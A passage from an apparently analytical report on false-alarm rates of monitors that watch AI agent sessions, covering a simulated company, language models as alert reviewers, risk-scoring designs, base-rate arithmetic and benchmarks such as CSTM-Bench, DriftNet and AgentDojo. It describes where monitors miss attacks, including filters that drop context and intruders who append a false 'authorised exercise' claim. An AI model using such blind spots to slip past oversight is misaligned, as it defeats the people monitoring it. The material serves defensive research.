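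These figures come from different detectors and different runs, so they can't be used to rank the causes. The launch was tested together with two other changes, so its share of the five extra alarms is unknown. There are no separate figures for profilers or routine sessions.

Backups were easy to handle because they follow a timetable. Between 01:00 and 04:30, copying between sites runs at about 30 times its daytime level. A check that compared each volume with the whole day raised all ten of its own false alarms on backup traffic. It also missed 12 of 14 attacks that involved heavy copying, because the nightly peaks made large volumes look normal. When Canale compared each volume with the same hour on other days, the check raised no false alarms of its own and caught 29 of 39 bulk-theft cases instead of 24. But Canale wrote the same-hour check after seeing that the other detectors had missed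 these attacks, so the result shows that this gap can be closed, but not how well the check would do on new attacks.

New software made the monitor miss malicious programs, which a false-alarm count would not show. A program's first appearance is a useful warning when new programs are rare. When new harmless programs appear every day, the frequency discount reduces that warning to almost nothing, even for malicious programs. Three hundred new programs a day is only one or two for each person in the simulated company, and a coding agent that compiles its own tools could easily exceed that rate.

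The malware classifier restored most of the lost detection because it reads the program itself. It found 95% of the malicious programs, with 1.6 false alarms a day at 300 new programs and 5.3 at 3,000. When the harmless programs came from build tools it had not seen in training, false alarms rose to 57 and 539 a day. This suggests that a team could set off many false alarms just by changing its compiler. Canale bound real program files to the simulated machines for this test, which makes it more realistic than most of the others.

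### Language models as reviewers

Canale also had language models review the combined alerts. Each model received an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. It could close the alert as benign or leave it for an analyst. Over a day and a half of simulated time, the models received 49 false alerts, 24 of which involved look-alikes. The table converts Canale's daily rates into counts.

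| Reviewer | False alerts left | Involving look-alikes | Other | Detected attacks lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 24 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 4 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals bypassing it | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that looks up further events | 14 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Gemini 4 read every alert and removed 20 of the 24 look-alikes and 24 of the 25 other false alerts, so four of the five false alerts that remained were look-alikes. A difference of three alerts in a single simulated run is weak evidence that look-alikes are harder to dismiss, though one would expect them to be. Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, so an analyst would never have heard of them. That loss is harder to attribute to chance.

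The models' instructions also helped them recognize the look-alikes by listing break-glass use during incidents, routine SRE sessions, backups, launches and profilers as common legitimate activity. That list covers five of the simulator's six categories. A real company could write a similar list, but it would not match the company's false alarms as closely. The list may also have made the models more likely to dismiss attacks that resembled something on it.

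In a further, suggestive experiment, Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts but left out ten attack types, including break-glass access without an incident. The instructions still described break-glass use during incidents as legitimate. Of 56 alerts about the malicious version, the model wrongly closed 25 after one pass through the training data and 10 after two. After Canale trained the one-pass model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, it wrongly closed between 41 and 55 in the main runs. The model had become more likely to close alerts of every kind, but this attack accounted for most of its mistakes on the types left out of training.

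The information in the alert probably contributed. The background shows whether an engineer is on call but doesn't list open incidents. The break-glass log records a justification and an incident, so the model may have to detect that the incident is missing from that one entry. In a real outage, the page that explains the other events is not suspicious in itself and may not be among the events that led to the alert.

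### Secret retrieval and deployment

Detection vendors often list the harmless activity they expect to trigger their rules. Elastic's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* describes a rule that fires when one identity successfully reads 20 or more different secrets from Amazon's store of passwords and keys within a few minutes. In its guide, which it drafted with generative AI and then reviewed, Elastic calls this "highly unusual" and associates it with stolen credentials.

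The same guide lists several ordinary reasons for it. An application may fetch all its secrets when it starts or when engineers roll out a new version. Deployment pipelines and configuration tools may read many secrets while setting up an environment, as in an infrastructure-as-code run, where software builds servers and permissions from written definitions. Elastic also tells analysts to ask the application's owners about a recent deployment, configuration reload or migration. At a company that deploys several times a day, reading 20 secrets in quick succession may not be unusual.

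Elastic suggests looking for supporting evidence by checking whether the same identity also explored permissions, for example by listing the account's users. Such activity would be good evidence against an application that only needs its database password, but weaker evidence against a configuration tool, which may have to find out which users exist before it can change their access. In the configuration tool's case, a session-aware monitor could treat two parts of one deployment as independent signs of an intrusion.

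Rotating credentials in response to an alert creates a similar problem. Elastic advises the security team to replace all the secrets that the suspicious identity read and to update the systems that depend on them. If one automation account makes these updates and reads each new secret, it could set off the rule again.

Elastic's *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager* describes a rule based on novelty rather than volume, so a newly launched service could trigger it by reading its first secret. According to the accompanying note, analysts should check whether that identity and machine should be reading that secret, and they can exempt known behaviour. But an exemption based on past behaviour can't prevent an alert at launch, because the service has no history yet.

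For the bulk rule, Elastic recommends exceptions for known service roles, expected network addresses and particular applications. These work best for automation with its own identity. If a coding agent shares an engineer's account, an exception for that account would also cover everything the engineer does. Elastic's notes describe what can cause false alarms under both rules, but not how often either rule fires on legitimate work.

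### Why outages are the hardest case

Responding to an outage involves most of the features that make other legitimate work look like an intrusion. The engineers may be working at night on machines they rarely touch, and each unfamiliar step adds to the risk score. They need elevated privileges because ordinary access has failed or is too limited. Outages are also harder to account for than routine work, because a monitor can learn when backups run and which service a profiler inspects, but it can't learn when an outage will happen.

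One of Canale's simulated attacks is an approval granted seconds after the request, followed by a change to a production job. Such a quick approval normally suggests that nobody read the request. It is much weaker evidence of that during an outage, when the approver may already be on the call with the engineer and know exactly what the request is for.

Sending diagnostic data to another team or a supplier, as in the database example, is the step that looks most like theft. The data may include a core dump, the copy of a program's memory saved when it crashes. Google disables core dumps because they can contain powerful secrets such as root access keys, even though this makes debugging harder. A company that allows core dumps and sends one to a supplier may disclose such secrets without the engineer realising.

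Outages tend to leave better records than most engineering work, including pages, approvals and incident numbers, which a monitor could check. One of Canale's correlation rules does a simple version of this, firing on break-glass access only if there was no page in the previous hour. But the rule would fire on a genuine repair if a second engineer took emergency access near the end of a three-hour outage, with no new page. The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the monitor is allowed to do. In Canale's test of automatic isolation, one of the people cut off was an engineer handling an incident.

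## How combining steps across a session changes the false-alarm rate

An engineer repairing a service during an outage may set off a dozen weak signals within an hour. Whether those signals become an alarm depends on how the monitor combines them. Public designs mostly use one of four rules, and each produces a different kind of false alarm.

### Four designs

| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | How it goes wrong on benign work |
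|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged step | A separate verdict on each step | An alarm if at least one verdict is bad | One mistaken verdict is enough, and a long session offers many chances for one |
| Accumulated risk | A score for each suspicious step | An alarm or a restriction when the total passes a threshold | Several signs of one task count as separate evidence |
| Whole log | Every message in order | One verdict from a language model | The model mistakes the shape of a sequence for its purpose |
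| Bounded memory | Only the most telling fragments | One verdict from a language model that reads those fragments | The ordinary messages that would explain the odd ones are missing |

Azarafrooz used the any-step rule as a baseline for work that spans several sessions. A language model reads each session separately, with the agent's written policy, and judges whether the session asks for something the policy forbids. If the model judges that even one session does, the rule flags the whole series, whatever the other sessions contain.

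*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer that keeps a running risk total for each session and each conversation. Suspicious events add to the total and expire after a set time. As the total rises, the system warns the agent not to follow instructions in fetched content, then blocks high-risk tools, and eventually stops the agent from starting sub-agents. A failure in the service that scans suspicious text also adds some risk, so a fault in the monitor can raise the total for a harmless session.

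*RATION* (2026) keeps a separate total for each quantity it tracks. Explicit limits stay fixed, but the behavioural thresholds can change. When a call would exceed one of these thresholds, the monitor holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. A harmless job that needs ten times the original threshold would therefore be interrupted about six times, whereas a fixed threshold might interrupt every further call. However, the threshold rises just as fast for a harmful job.

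For the whole-log rule, Azarafrooz put every incoming message from all the sessions into one prompt, in time order and with the same policy. A language model then decided whether the messages showed an attack and where it began. The prompt includes any innocent explanation the messages contain, but their pattern can still mislead the model. It wrongly flagged some harmless series in which a long run of approvals ended with one more request, or in which two agents each received half of a task. Security vocabulary may also mislead it. Li's test set includes harmless text full of such words to catch word-matching rules that would flag it, and a language model reading an incident log could make a similar mistake.

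Bounded memory gives the model a much smaller selection of messages. In Azarafrooz's version, a language model first writes example sentences that comply with the agent's policy. The system converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and scores each incoming message by its distance from the examples. It keeps only messages that score at or above the 90th percentile of the compliant examples. Once it holds more than 50, it merges entries that lie close together. The final model reads the remaining entries in order of weight rather than time, with the most unusual messages generally first.

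The filter is set so that about a tenth of the compliant examples would pass it. If real benign messages resemble those examples, the model would receive only about the 20 most unusual messages from a series of 200 harmless ones, without the routine messages around them. A request to find out why a service is down is ordinary for an operations agent, so the filter would probably drop it, even though it explains much of what follows. The benchmark hardly tests the 50-message limit, because its scenarios average about 22 messages and would rarely reach it.

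*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) also uses a compact memory. A memory manager updates a short, security-focused record as the agent works, and a judge uses it to assess the agent's next action. But the record keeps only what looks relevant to security at the time, so it can omit a fact that matters later. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *TRACE* for weak early signs of an attack, and it applies equally to early signs that the work is legitimate. Their system gives the final judge both the complete log and a compressed version.

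### One mistaken step

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a benign step with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent of one another. Under the any-step rule, a benign session of *n* steps escapes an alarm only if the monitor judges all *n* correctly. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for single actions in Claude Code. At that rate, if errors are independent, a benign session of 200 steps has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is 18% for 50 steps and 98% for 1,000. To keep it at 1% for 200-step sessions, the monitor could wrongly flag only one benign step in 20,000.

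These figures are illustrations, because real mistakes cluster. A monitor that misreads one step of a deployment will often misread the next for the same reason. For sessions of 200 steps, a per-step rate of 0.4% could produce a session rate anywhere from 0.4% to 80%. The session rate would be 0.4% if all the false flags fell in a few sessions where the monitor flagged every step, and 80% if no session had more than one false flag.

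When false flags cluster, the false-alarm rate falls for the any-step rule but rises for rules that wait for repeated flags. Anthropic's Claude Code uses a rule of the second kind. When an action is blocked, the session continues, and the agent receives the refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and escalates to the user. The table compares independent mistakes with a simple case of clustering, in which the action after a false refusal has a 50% chance of being falsely refused too. The overall false-refusal rate is 0.4% in both cases.

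| In a benign session of 200 actions | Independent mistakes | Clustered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false refusal | 55% | 33% |
| Three false refusals in a row | about 0.001% | about 10% |

The 50% figure is invented, but false refusals probably do cluster somewhat, because an agent's second attempt may well resemble the one the classifier just refused. Whether a session reaches the limit of 20 depends more on its length. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would accumulate 20 false refusals in about 5,000 actions on average.

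The same mistakes can therefore produce very different false-alarm rates, depending on what one counts. Suppose a monitor applies the any-step rule to 1,000 benign sessions of 200 actions each and to one attack, which it catches. Its mistakes cluster as in the table above, and it sends one alert for each flagged session.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per action | 800 of 200,000 benign actions | 0.4% |
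| False-positive rate per session | about 330 of 1,000 benign sessions | 33% |
| Benign share of alerts | about 330 of 331 alerts | 99.7% |

A developer would notice the per-action false-alarm rate as interruptions, while an analyst would care more about the number of sessions to review. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which deals with people who query a model to copy it, reports false alarms both per query and per session, because the per-query rate may understate the risk of a false alarm for heavy but harmless users. A coding agent on a long task faces much the same risk.

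A risk score can also depend directly on session length. The score in *Let Them Steal* includes a term that grows with every query, up to a cap. In the paper's worst case for a harmless session of 50 queries, only the last 15 could trigger an alarm. By the same formula, 215 queries could do so in a session of 250, even if the user's queries were no more suspicious.

### Evidence that comes from the same task

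Adding up evidence across a session should be safer than reacting to a single step if several weak signs together are stronger evidence than one. Whether they are depends on why they occur together.

The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a piece of evidence is in attacks than in benign sessions. It converts the odds of an attack before the evidence *E* into the odds afterwards:

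$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{benign}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{benign})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{benign})}$$

Suppose three steps, such as searching configuration files, reading a secret and uploading an archive, each occur in 50% of attacks and 5% of benign sessions, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the steps are independent within both groups, the monitor can multiply the three ratios to get a combined ratio of 1,000. A monitor that scores sessions by adding the logarithms of the ratios is doing the same calculation.

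Suppose 4% of benign sessions contain a common debugging task that involves all three steps. Each step can still occur in 5% of benign sessions overall, so checking the individual rates would not reveal that the steps tend to occur together.

| | All three steps in attacks | All three steps in benign sessions | Likelihood ratio | Benign sessions affected, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 12.5% | 0.0125% | 1,000 | 125 |
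| One task produces all three | 12.5% | 4% | about 3 | 40,000 |

The monitor that multiplies the ratios overstates the evidence by a factor of about 320. After the first step of the debugging task, the other two add little evidence because they usually follow. The steps may also occur together in attacks, but the combined ratio still couldn't exceed 12.5, because if each step occurs in only 50% of attacks, all three can't occur together in more than 50%.

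*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) found this effect in practice. It tested a detector that looks for an agent retrieving something from its memory and then sending something out. The false-alarm rate, about 41% of benign sessions across 13 models, depended on how often the harmless task itself led the agent to retrieve and then send. The researchers had expected the rate to increase steadily with the number of facts stored in memory, but it did not. In a supplementary set of 200 sessions, the agent never produced the retrieve-then-send sequence.

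Canale's accumulated score has the same weakness. Apart from the decay over time, the score combines weights as the any-step formula combines independent probabilities. Three different signals with a weight of 0.4 each would raise the risk to 0.78, above the alert threshold of 0.7, even if one repair caused all three.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, correct for part of this problem. Their monitor gives each action a score *S*:

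$$B=w_{123}\max(D_1,D_2,D_3)+w_4D_4+w_5D_5,\qquad S=B\left(1+\frac{\lambda D_6}{3}\right)$$

The first three terms rate the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target and the danger of the command. *D*₄ is the risk from recent high-risk decisions in the session, *D*₅ reflects how little the monitor trusts the agent, and *D*₆ measures signs that someone has planted instructions. The *w* terms and λ are weights. If an agent uses a powerful tool to read a password file, the tool and the target both score highly, but the maximum counts only the higher of the two. Wang and colleagues chose the maximum so that several descriptions of one effect would not count as independent evidence.

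The maximum applies only within a single action, so two debugging steps that the monitor wrongly rates as high-risk would still raise *D*₄ and the third step's score. The harm is limited because old risk expires and the score only helps decide which actions go to a language model for closer review. Some overstated scores would therefore lead to extra reviews rather than false alarms.

### Rare attacks and common look-alikes

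When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Suppose there are ten attacks in a million sessions, and the monitor catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per session. It will raise about 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

Axelsson (1999) applied the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be.

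Improving detection makes much less difference than lowering the false-alarm rate. At the lower rate, if a detector caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. The number of false alarms also depends on whether the rate applies to events or single records. Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, so one false alarm per 100,000 events means one a day. The same rate applied to single records would mean ten a day.

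Axelsson assumed that staff would soon ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), acknowledges that nobody had tested this in computer security. It relies on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem with "waiting-time" policies, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting for more signals would help only if they added new information, and the later steps of the debugging task add very little.

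Axelsson also expected log data to grow faster than intrusions, which would make the problem worse. King and colleagues recorded sessions that averaged about 3,500 system events, so fewer than 300 agent sessions would match the imagined site's daily total.

Some benign sessions are more likely than others to cause a false alarm, which the discussion so far has ignored. Suppose 2% of a million benign sessions resemble harmful ones, and the monitor flags 20% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. It would then raise 4,000 false alarms on the sessions that resemble harmful ones and 98 on all the others.

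| Benign sessions | Number | False-positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| All others | 980,000 | 0.01% | 98 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.41% | 4,098 |

Look-alikes cause about 98% of the false alarms. Halving their false-alarm rate would remove 2,000 alarms, compared with 49 for halving the rate on ordinary sessions. A developer who tested this monitor only on ordinary sessions would measure a rate of 0.01% and underestimate the overall rate by a factor of about 40.

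The overall rate also depends on what share of a company's sessions are look-alikes. If the share is 10%, perhaps because the company's engineers handle many outages, the same monitor would have a false-positive rate of about 2%. This is a good reason to report the two groups separately, as Azarafrooz does. A company can then weight the two rates by its own mix of sessions, although it would first have to estimate that mix.

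The choice of harmless sessions can distort a test in other ways. The first false-positive rate for the memory detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* came from sessions with poisoned memories in which the defence had prevented a theft. The 41% rate came from a later test on ordinary benign use.

### The benign share of alerts

The share of alerts that are benign doesn't determine the false-positive rate, because it leaves out the harmless work that never raised an alert. Suppose two companies each have 10 attacks, and their monitors each raise 9 true alerts and 891 false ones, so 99% of alerts are benign at both. If the first company examined a million sessions and the second only 10,000, the false-positive rate is about 0.09% at the first and 9% at the second.

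The benign share of alerts can also rise while the monitor improves. If the first company halved its false alerts but suffered one attack instead of ten, about 99.8% of its alerts would be benign. Intezer's finding that 94% of AI-related alerts were noise is a useful measure of what analysts have to deal with, but it also can't be converted into a false-positive rate, because it doesn't include a count of the harmless agent activity that triggered no alert.

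### When memory prevents a false alarm

Session memory can also lower the false-positive rate, because earlier steps may explain a later one. In the database example, reading the password looks much more routine to a monitor that has seen the engineer's request.

*Parallax* (2026) reports that its system, in the strictest setting, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions typical of development work. In four of these cases, the evaluator couldn't fully interpret a command without information about the agent's state. The other 14 came from a classifier trained on a different kind of text, so memory would probably not have helped. Similarly, Anthropic tried a classifier that received the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages, and it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

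An explanation is evidence with a likelihood ratio below one. Suppose a matching request comes before the three debugging steps in 80% of the benign sessions that contain them, but in only 5% of the attacks that do. The request then has a ratio of one-sixteenth, which lowers the combined ratio from about 3 to about 0.2. The sequence including the request is therefore about five times as common in benign sessions as in attacks.

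A session's risk score cannot account for an innocent explanation if evidence can only raise it. Li's risk totals fall when entries expire or a session ends, and Canale's score decays over time, but neither has a term for an innocent explanation. An engineer with a good reason for every step would still have to wait for the score to fall.

Letting explanations lower a score is risky because an intruder may supply a false one. Some attacks in Azarafrooz's benchmark end with a message claiming that the earlier activity was an authorised exercise, and the benchmark counts the attack as missed if the monitor withdraws its alarm in response. Wang and colleagues let operators record what a session needs to do, but only through channels that the agent's inputs can't influence, and the record can only make the monitor stricter. The reviewing model can lower a risk rating only with a separately checked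 clearance for that particular action, and firm evidence of danger still overrides that clearance.

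## False-alarm rates measured in benchmarks

In CSTM-Bench, Azarafrooz compared how monitors combine steps by running three of the designs described above on the same harmless sessions: a judge that reads each session separately, a reader that gets the full log, and a reader with bounded memory. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they differ mainly in how much of the history the model receives.

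### Three readers on the same scenarios

The benchmark has 54 scenarios, each a series of sessions with an agent in a particular role. An attack runs through 26 scenarios, 14 contain plain benign work, and 14 contain hard benign work that resembles an attack. Each of the seven roles, which include customer support, code review and operations, has its own written policy.

The hard scenarios follow two patterns, each written once for every role. In the first, a long run of harmless approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing. In the second, two agents working in parallel each receive half of an instruction, and the halves look coordinated only when read together.

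A language model wrote the conversations, and Azarafrooz padded them with other text to make them realistically long. The padding had to suit the agent's role. Program code in a customer-support chat, for example, could make a reader think the agent had broken its rule against running code, causing a false alarm unrelated to the pattern under test.

| Reader | Attacks caught, of 26 | Plain benign scenarios flagged, of 14 | Hard benign scenarios flagged, of 14 |
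|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 (100%) | 3 (21.4%) | 9 (64.3%) |
| Full-log reader | 23 (88.5%) | 0 (0%) | 7 (50.0%) |
| Bounded-memory reader | 25 (96.2%) | 0 (0%) | 3 (21.4%) |

In a second version of the benchmark, which reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect, the three readers caught 14, 13 and 19 attacks respectively. The benign scenarios and the false alarms stayed the same.

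The per-session judge caught every attack in the first version but also flagged three scenarios that contained only ordinary, legitimate work. Benign scenarios average about 17 sessions, so under the any-step rule, a false-flag rate of about 1.4% per session would be enough to produce that result if the judge's mistakes were independent.

The full-log reader flagged none of the plain benign scenarios and half of the hard ones. Testing it on the plain scenarios alone would have given a false-positive rate of zero.

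The bounded-memory reader saw less of the history than the full-log reader, but it raised fewer false alarms and caught two more attacks. Azarafrooz argues that the hard scenarios mislead the model through their overall pattern, and that the bounded-memory reader sees much less of that pattern because only a few of the approvals and half-instructions pass the memory filter.

That advantage may not carry over to debugging, where the filter would probably drop the ordinary request that explains the suspicious steps. CSTM-Bench includes an attack in which a supposed engineer debugs a failed connection, reads a configuration file and eventually sends data outside the company, but it has no benign scenario in which an agent reads a password and uploads logs. A reader that flagged every such sequence would get credit for catching the attack without being penalised for flagging genuine repairs.

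### How much 14 scenarios can establish

With so few scenarios, the rates are very uncertain. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the hard scenarios.

| Reader | Hard benign scenarios flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 9 of 14 | 35% to 87% |
| Full-log reader | 7 of 14 | 23% to 77% |
| Bounded-memory reader | 3 of 14 | 5% to 51% |

The intervals for the full-log and bounded-memory readers overlap considerably. Because both readers saw the same scenarios, the comparison is somewhat more precise than the overlap implies, but still not precise enough to show that their false-alarm rates differ. Even if the bounded-memory reader's three false alarms were all among the full-log reader's seven, a difference of four would arise by chance about one time in eight.

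The contrast between plain and hard scenarios is better supported. If the full-log reader were equally likely to flag either kind, a split as uneven as 0 and 7 would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes the scenarios are independent, but the hard ones are two patterns repeated across seven roles, and a reader that misreads a pattern in one role may misread it in others.

The 14 plain scenarios produced no false alarms, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 23%. Most of a company's sessions are presumably plain, so even a low false-alarm rate on them could produce more false alarms than all the look-alike sessions together.

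The comparison has other limitations. The bounded-memory reader had its own instructions, adapted to a shortened log, and Azarafrooz does not establish how much of its advantage came from them. All the instructions were first drafts, and all the readers used the same model. Only six of the 14 hard scenarios involve technical roles (operations, code review and data processing). Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as a rough indication, which seems right. The benchmark gives good reason to test on hard benign cases, but it can't provide a false-alarm rate for engineering work.

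### Deciding that a hard case is harmless

The accuracy of a false-positive rate depends on correct labels, and benign scenarios that resemble violations are difficult to label. Azarafrooz wrote six generators for hard benign scenarios but used only two. An audit found that the other four tended to produce scenarios in which someone actually broke the agent's policy. If those scenarios had stayed in the benchmark with a benign label, a monitor that correctly flagged them would have received a worse score.

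This probably had a cause beyond careless writing. Sensible policies restrict many of the same features that make a session look like an attack, such as broad access or data leaving the company, so an author who adds them to make a benign case harder can easily turn it into a violation. Removing the doubtful cases solves that problem, but the look-alikes left in the test set are unusually easy to confirm as benign.

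The remaining labels are not entirely clear either. Azarafrooz writes in one passage that the policy forbids every action the hard scenarios probe, and in another that the final request always falls within what the policy allows. A flag is a false alarm only if the second description is correct. If two of the seven hard scenarios that the full-log reader flagged were real violations, its false-positive rate would be 5 of 12, or 42%, instead of 50%.

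Real engineering also has many cases that don't fit a single benign label, such as the keychain export, which was legitimate but unsafe.

### DriftNet's mistakes on coding tasks

A much larger test shows what kinds of technical work can trigger false alarms. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads. DriftNet examines a session's log to judge whether the agent obeyed such instructions. It also checks whether the agent's actions involve addresses outside the user's known contacts and domains.

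Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 synthetic sessions covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. They reported results for four groups separately and compared DriftNet with a simple baseline that counts suspicious words, outside recipients and similar features.

| Type of session | Number | Flagged by the baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign work | 525 | 47 (9.0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
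| Benign work that resembles an attack | 204 | 17 (8.3%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Attack that the agent resisted | 218 | 37 (17.0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Attack that succeeded | 775 | 449 (57.9%) | 763 (98.5%) |

Of DriftNet's 14 false alarms on benign work, six were in coding and six in web browsing. Half of the coding cases were ordinary sessions and half were sessions designed to look like attacks. They involved applying security patches, running clean-up commands and inspecting logs. DriftNet classified these routine jobs as things an intruder does after getting in. Its false-positive rate was 3.1% for coding, about twice its overall rate of 1.5%, and zero for medical work.

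The web cases had a simpler cause. Legitimate browsing often leads to sites outside the user's known domains, and DriftNet treats outside addresses as a warning sign. A coding agent that looks up documentation or downloads a package could easily trigger the same false alarm.

Raising the alert threshold would not have helped much, because DriftNet gave 12 of the 14 sessions an attack probability above 99%. A security team that sorted its alerts by this score would find the false alarms near the top.

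The deliberate look-alikes in this test may not have been very hard. The baseline flagged them slightly less often than ordinary work, so they looked no more suspicious on the surface. DriftNet flagged them about twice as often as ordinary work, but that difference could be due to chance, since there were only six false alarms in one group and eight in the other. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's examples are a security-warning email that the agent has to handle and an audit address within the user's own organisation. Neither is nearly as hard a test as a debugging session that uses a password and sends out logs.

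The sessions were also short, with three to eleven steps, and a single language model generated all of them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that the fictional company a session belongs to strongly predicts whether it contains an attack. Guessing from the company alone would be right 86.9% of the time. DriftNet could have picked up some of that information from names in the text, so its low false-positive rates may not hold for sessions from a real company.

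### Where the 29.3% figure comes from

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, by Zheng and colleagues, cites a higher rate: formal monitors, which check a log against rules written in mathematical logic, fire on 29.3% of benign runs. The figure comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), and the original experiment explains why it is so high.

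Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. They applied the rules to existing recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. In the main test, on runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o, at least one rule fired on 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The rules also fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%).

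In the AgentDojo runs, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so no one can approve a particular action. The rules therefore fired on every action of a risky type, and Kekatos and colleagues say that a simple keyword list would have reached the same verdicts. The rules fired on 79.2% of benign runs in banking tasks, where moving money is often the whole job, and on 11.1% of benign runs in travel tasks.

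The 29.3% rate therefore comes from applying rules that depend on approvals to logs that contain none, so it isn't a general rate for formal monitors. It doesn't cover engineering either, since AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. The false-alarm rate also depends on which tools count as risky. It ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% when Kekatos and colleagues sorted the tools in four different ways.

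An alarm from these rules is weak evidence of an attack, because it is only 2.4 times as common in successful attacks as in benign runs. If one run in a thousand were a successful attack, roughly one alarm in 400 would be real.

Kekatos and colleagues then changed two rules to use some relevant history. One now fired only on payments to someone not in earlier account records, and the other only on emails to someone not in the user's contacts or calendar.

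| Rule | Benign runs flagged | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 44.0% | 79.2% |
| Payment to an unknown recipient | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| Any outgoing message or upload | 15.2% | 42.5% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 10.9% | 39.2% |

The narrower rules fire on a subset of the same actions, so they could only reduce false alarms, and the more informative result is that they missed relatively few of the attacks the broader rules caught. These tests used only 25 benign banking runs and 46 office runs, but when Kekatos and colleagues pooled runs from all the models in AgentDojo, the two rules removed 75 and 37 false alarms respectively. An engineering monitor could similarly distinguish uploading logs to a support system the company has used before from uploading them to an unfamiliar address.

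### Other tests that report harmless work separately

Zheng and colleagues also ran their own benchmark, which pairs each hazardous case with a similar harmless one. It covers the sixteen infrastructure operations mentioned earlier and tests what happens if something changes between an agent's decision and its action. For example, an agent may be about to promote a validated copy of data for wider use. A routine audit note and a failed validation would both give the copy a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

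Zheng and colleagues compared three guards on 1,600 harmless changes each. The guard that blocked the action after any change stopped all of the harmless cases. The one that checked the version number stopped 80%, and the one that checked the safety conditions stopped none. All three prevented every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. But the third guard allowed all five additional hazards that nobody had written into its conditions, so its zero false-alarm rate depended on a list of conditions that could be incomplete.

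The 80% result also shows how the mix of changes in a benchmark can determine a false-positive rate. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 altered the version number, and the second guard blocked all of those and none of the rest. With a different mix, the guard's rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on 260 benign tasks and 42 malicious ones, based on records from Uber, where the monitor covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. The monitor first screens everything with a lightweight language-model check, then investigates suspicious cases using company policies and the source code of the tools involved. It raised no false alarms and caught 67% of the attacks, whereas the other systems tested flagged up to 40 benign tasks.

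Records from a real company make the benign tasks more believable, but zero false alarms out of 260 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. If that rate applied to whole sessions, Uber could get about 140 false alarms a day. Li and colleagues also ran their monitor on AgentDojo, where it caught every attack and raised three false alarms across 93 tasks. This is far better than the general rules in Kekatos and colleagues' experiment, though the two teams used different selections of runs. Li and colleagues' monitor can read the user's request and the agent's reasoning, which probably explains some of the difference.

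*Parallax*, one of two other studies that tested development work more directly, blocked 18 of 50 ordinary development actions in its strictest setting and none in its default setting. The default skips a classifier for the types of action that the classifier tends to misjudge, and sends them to a second evaluator that considers the context. These rates are for single actions, not whole sessions.

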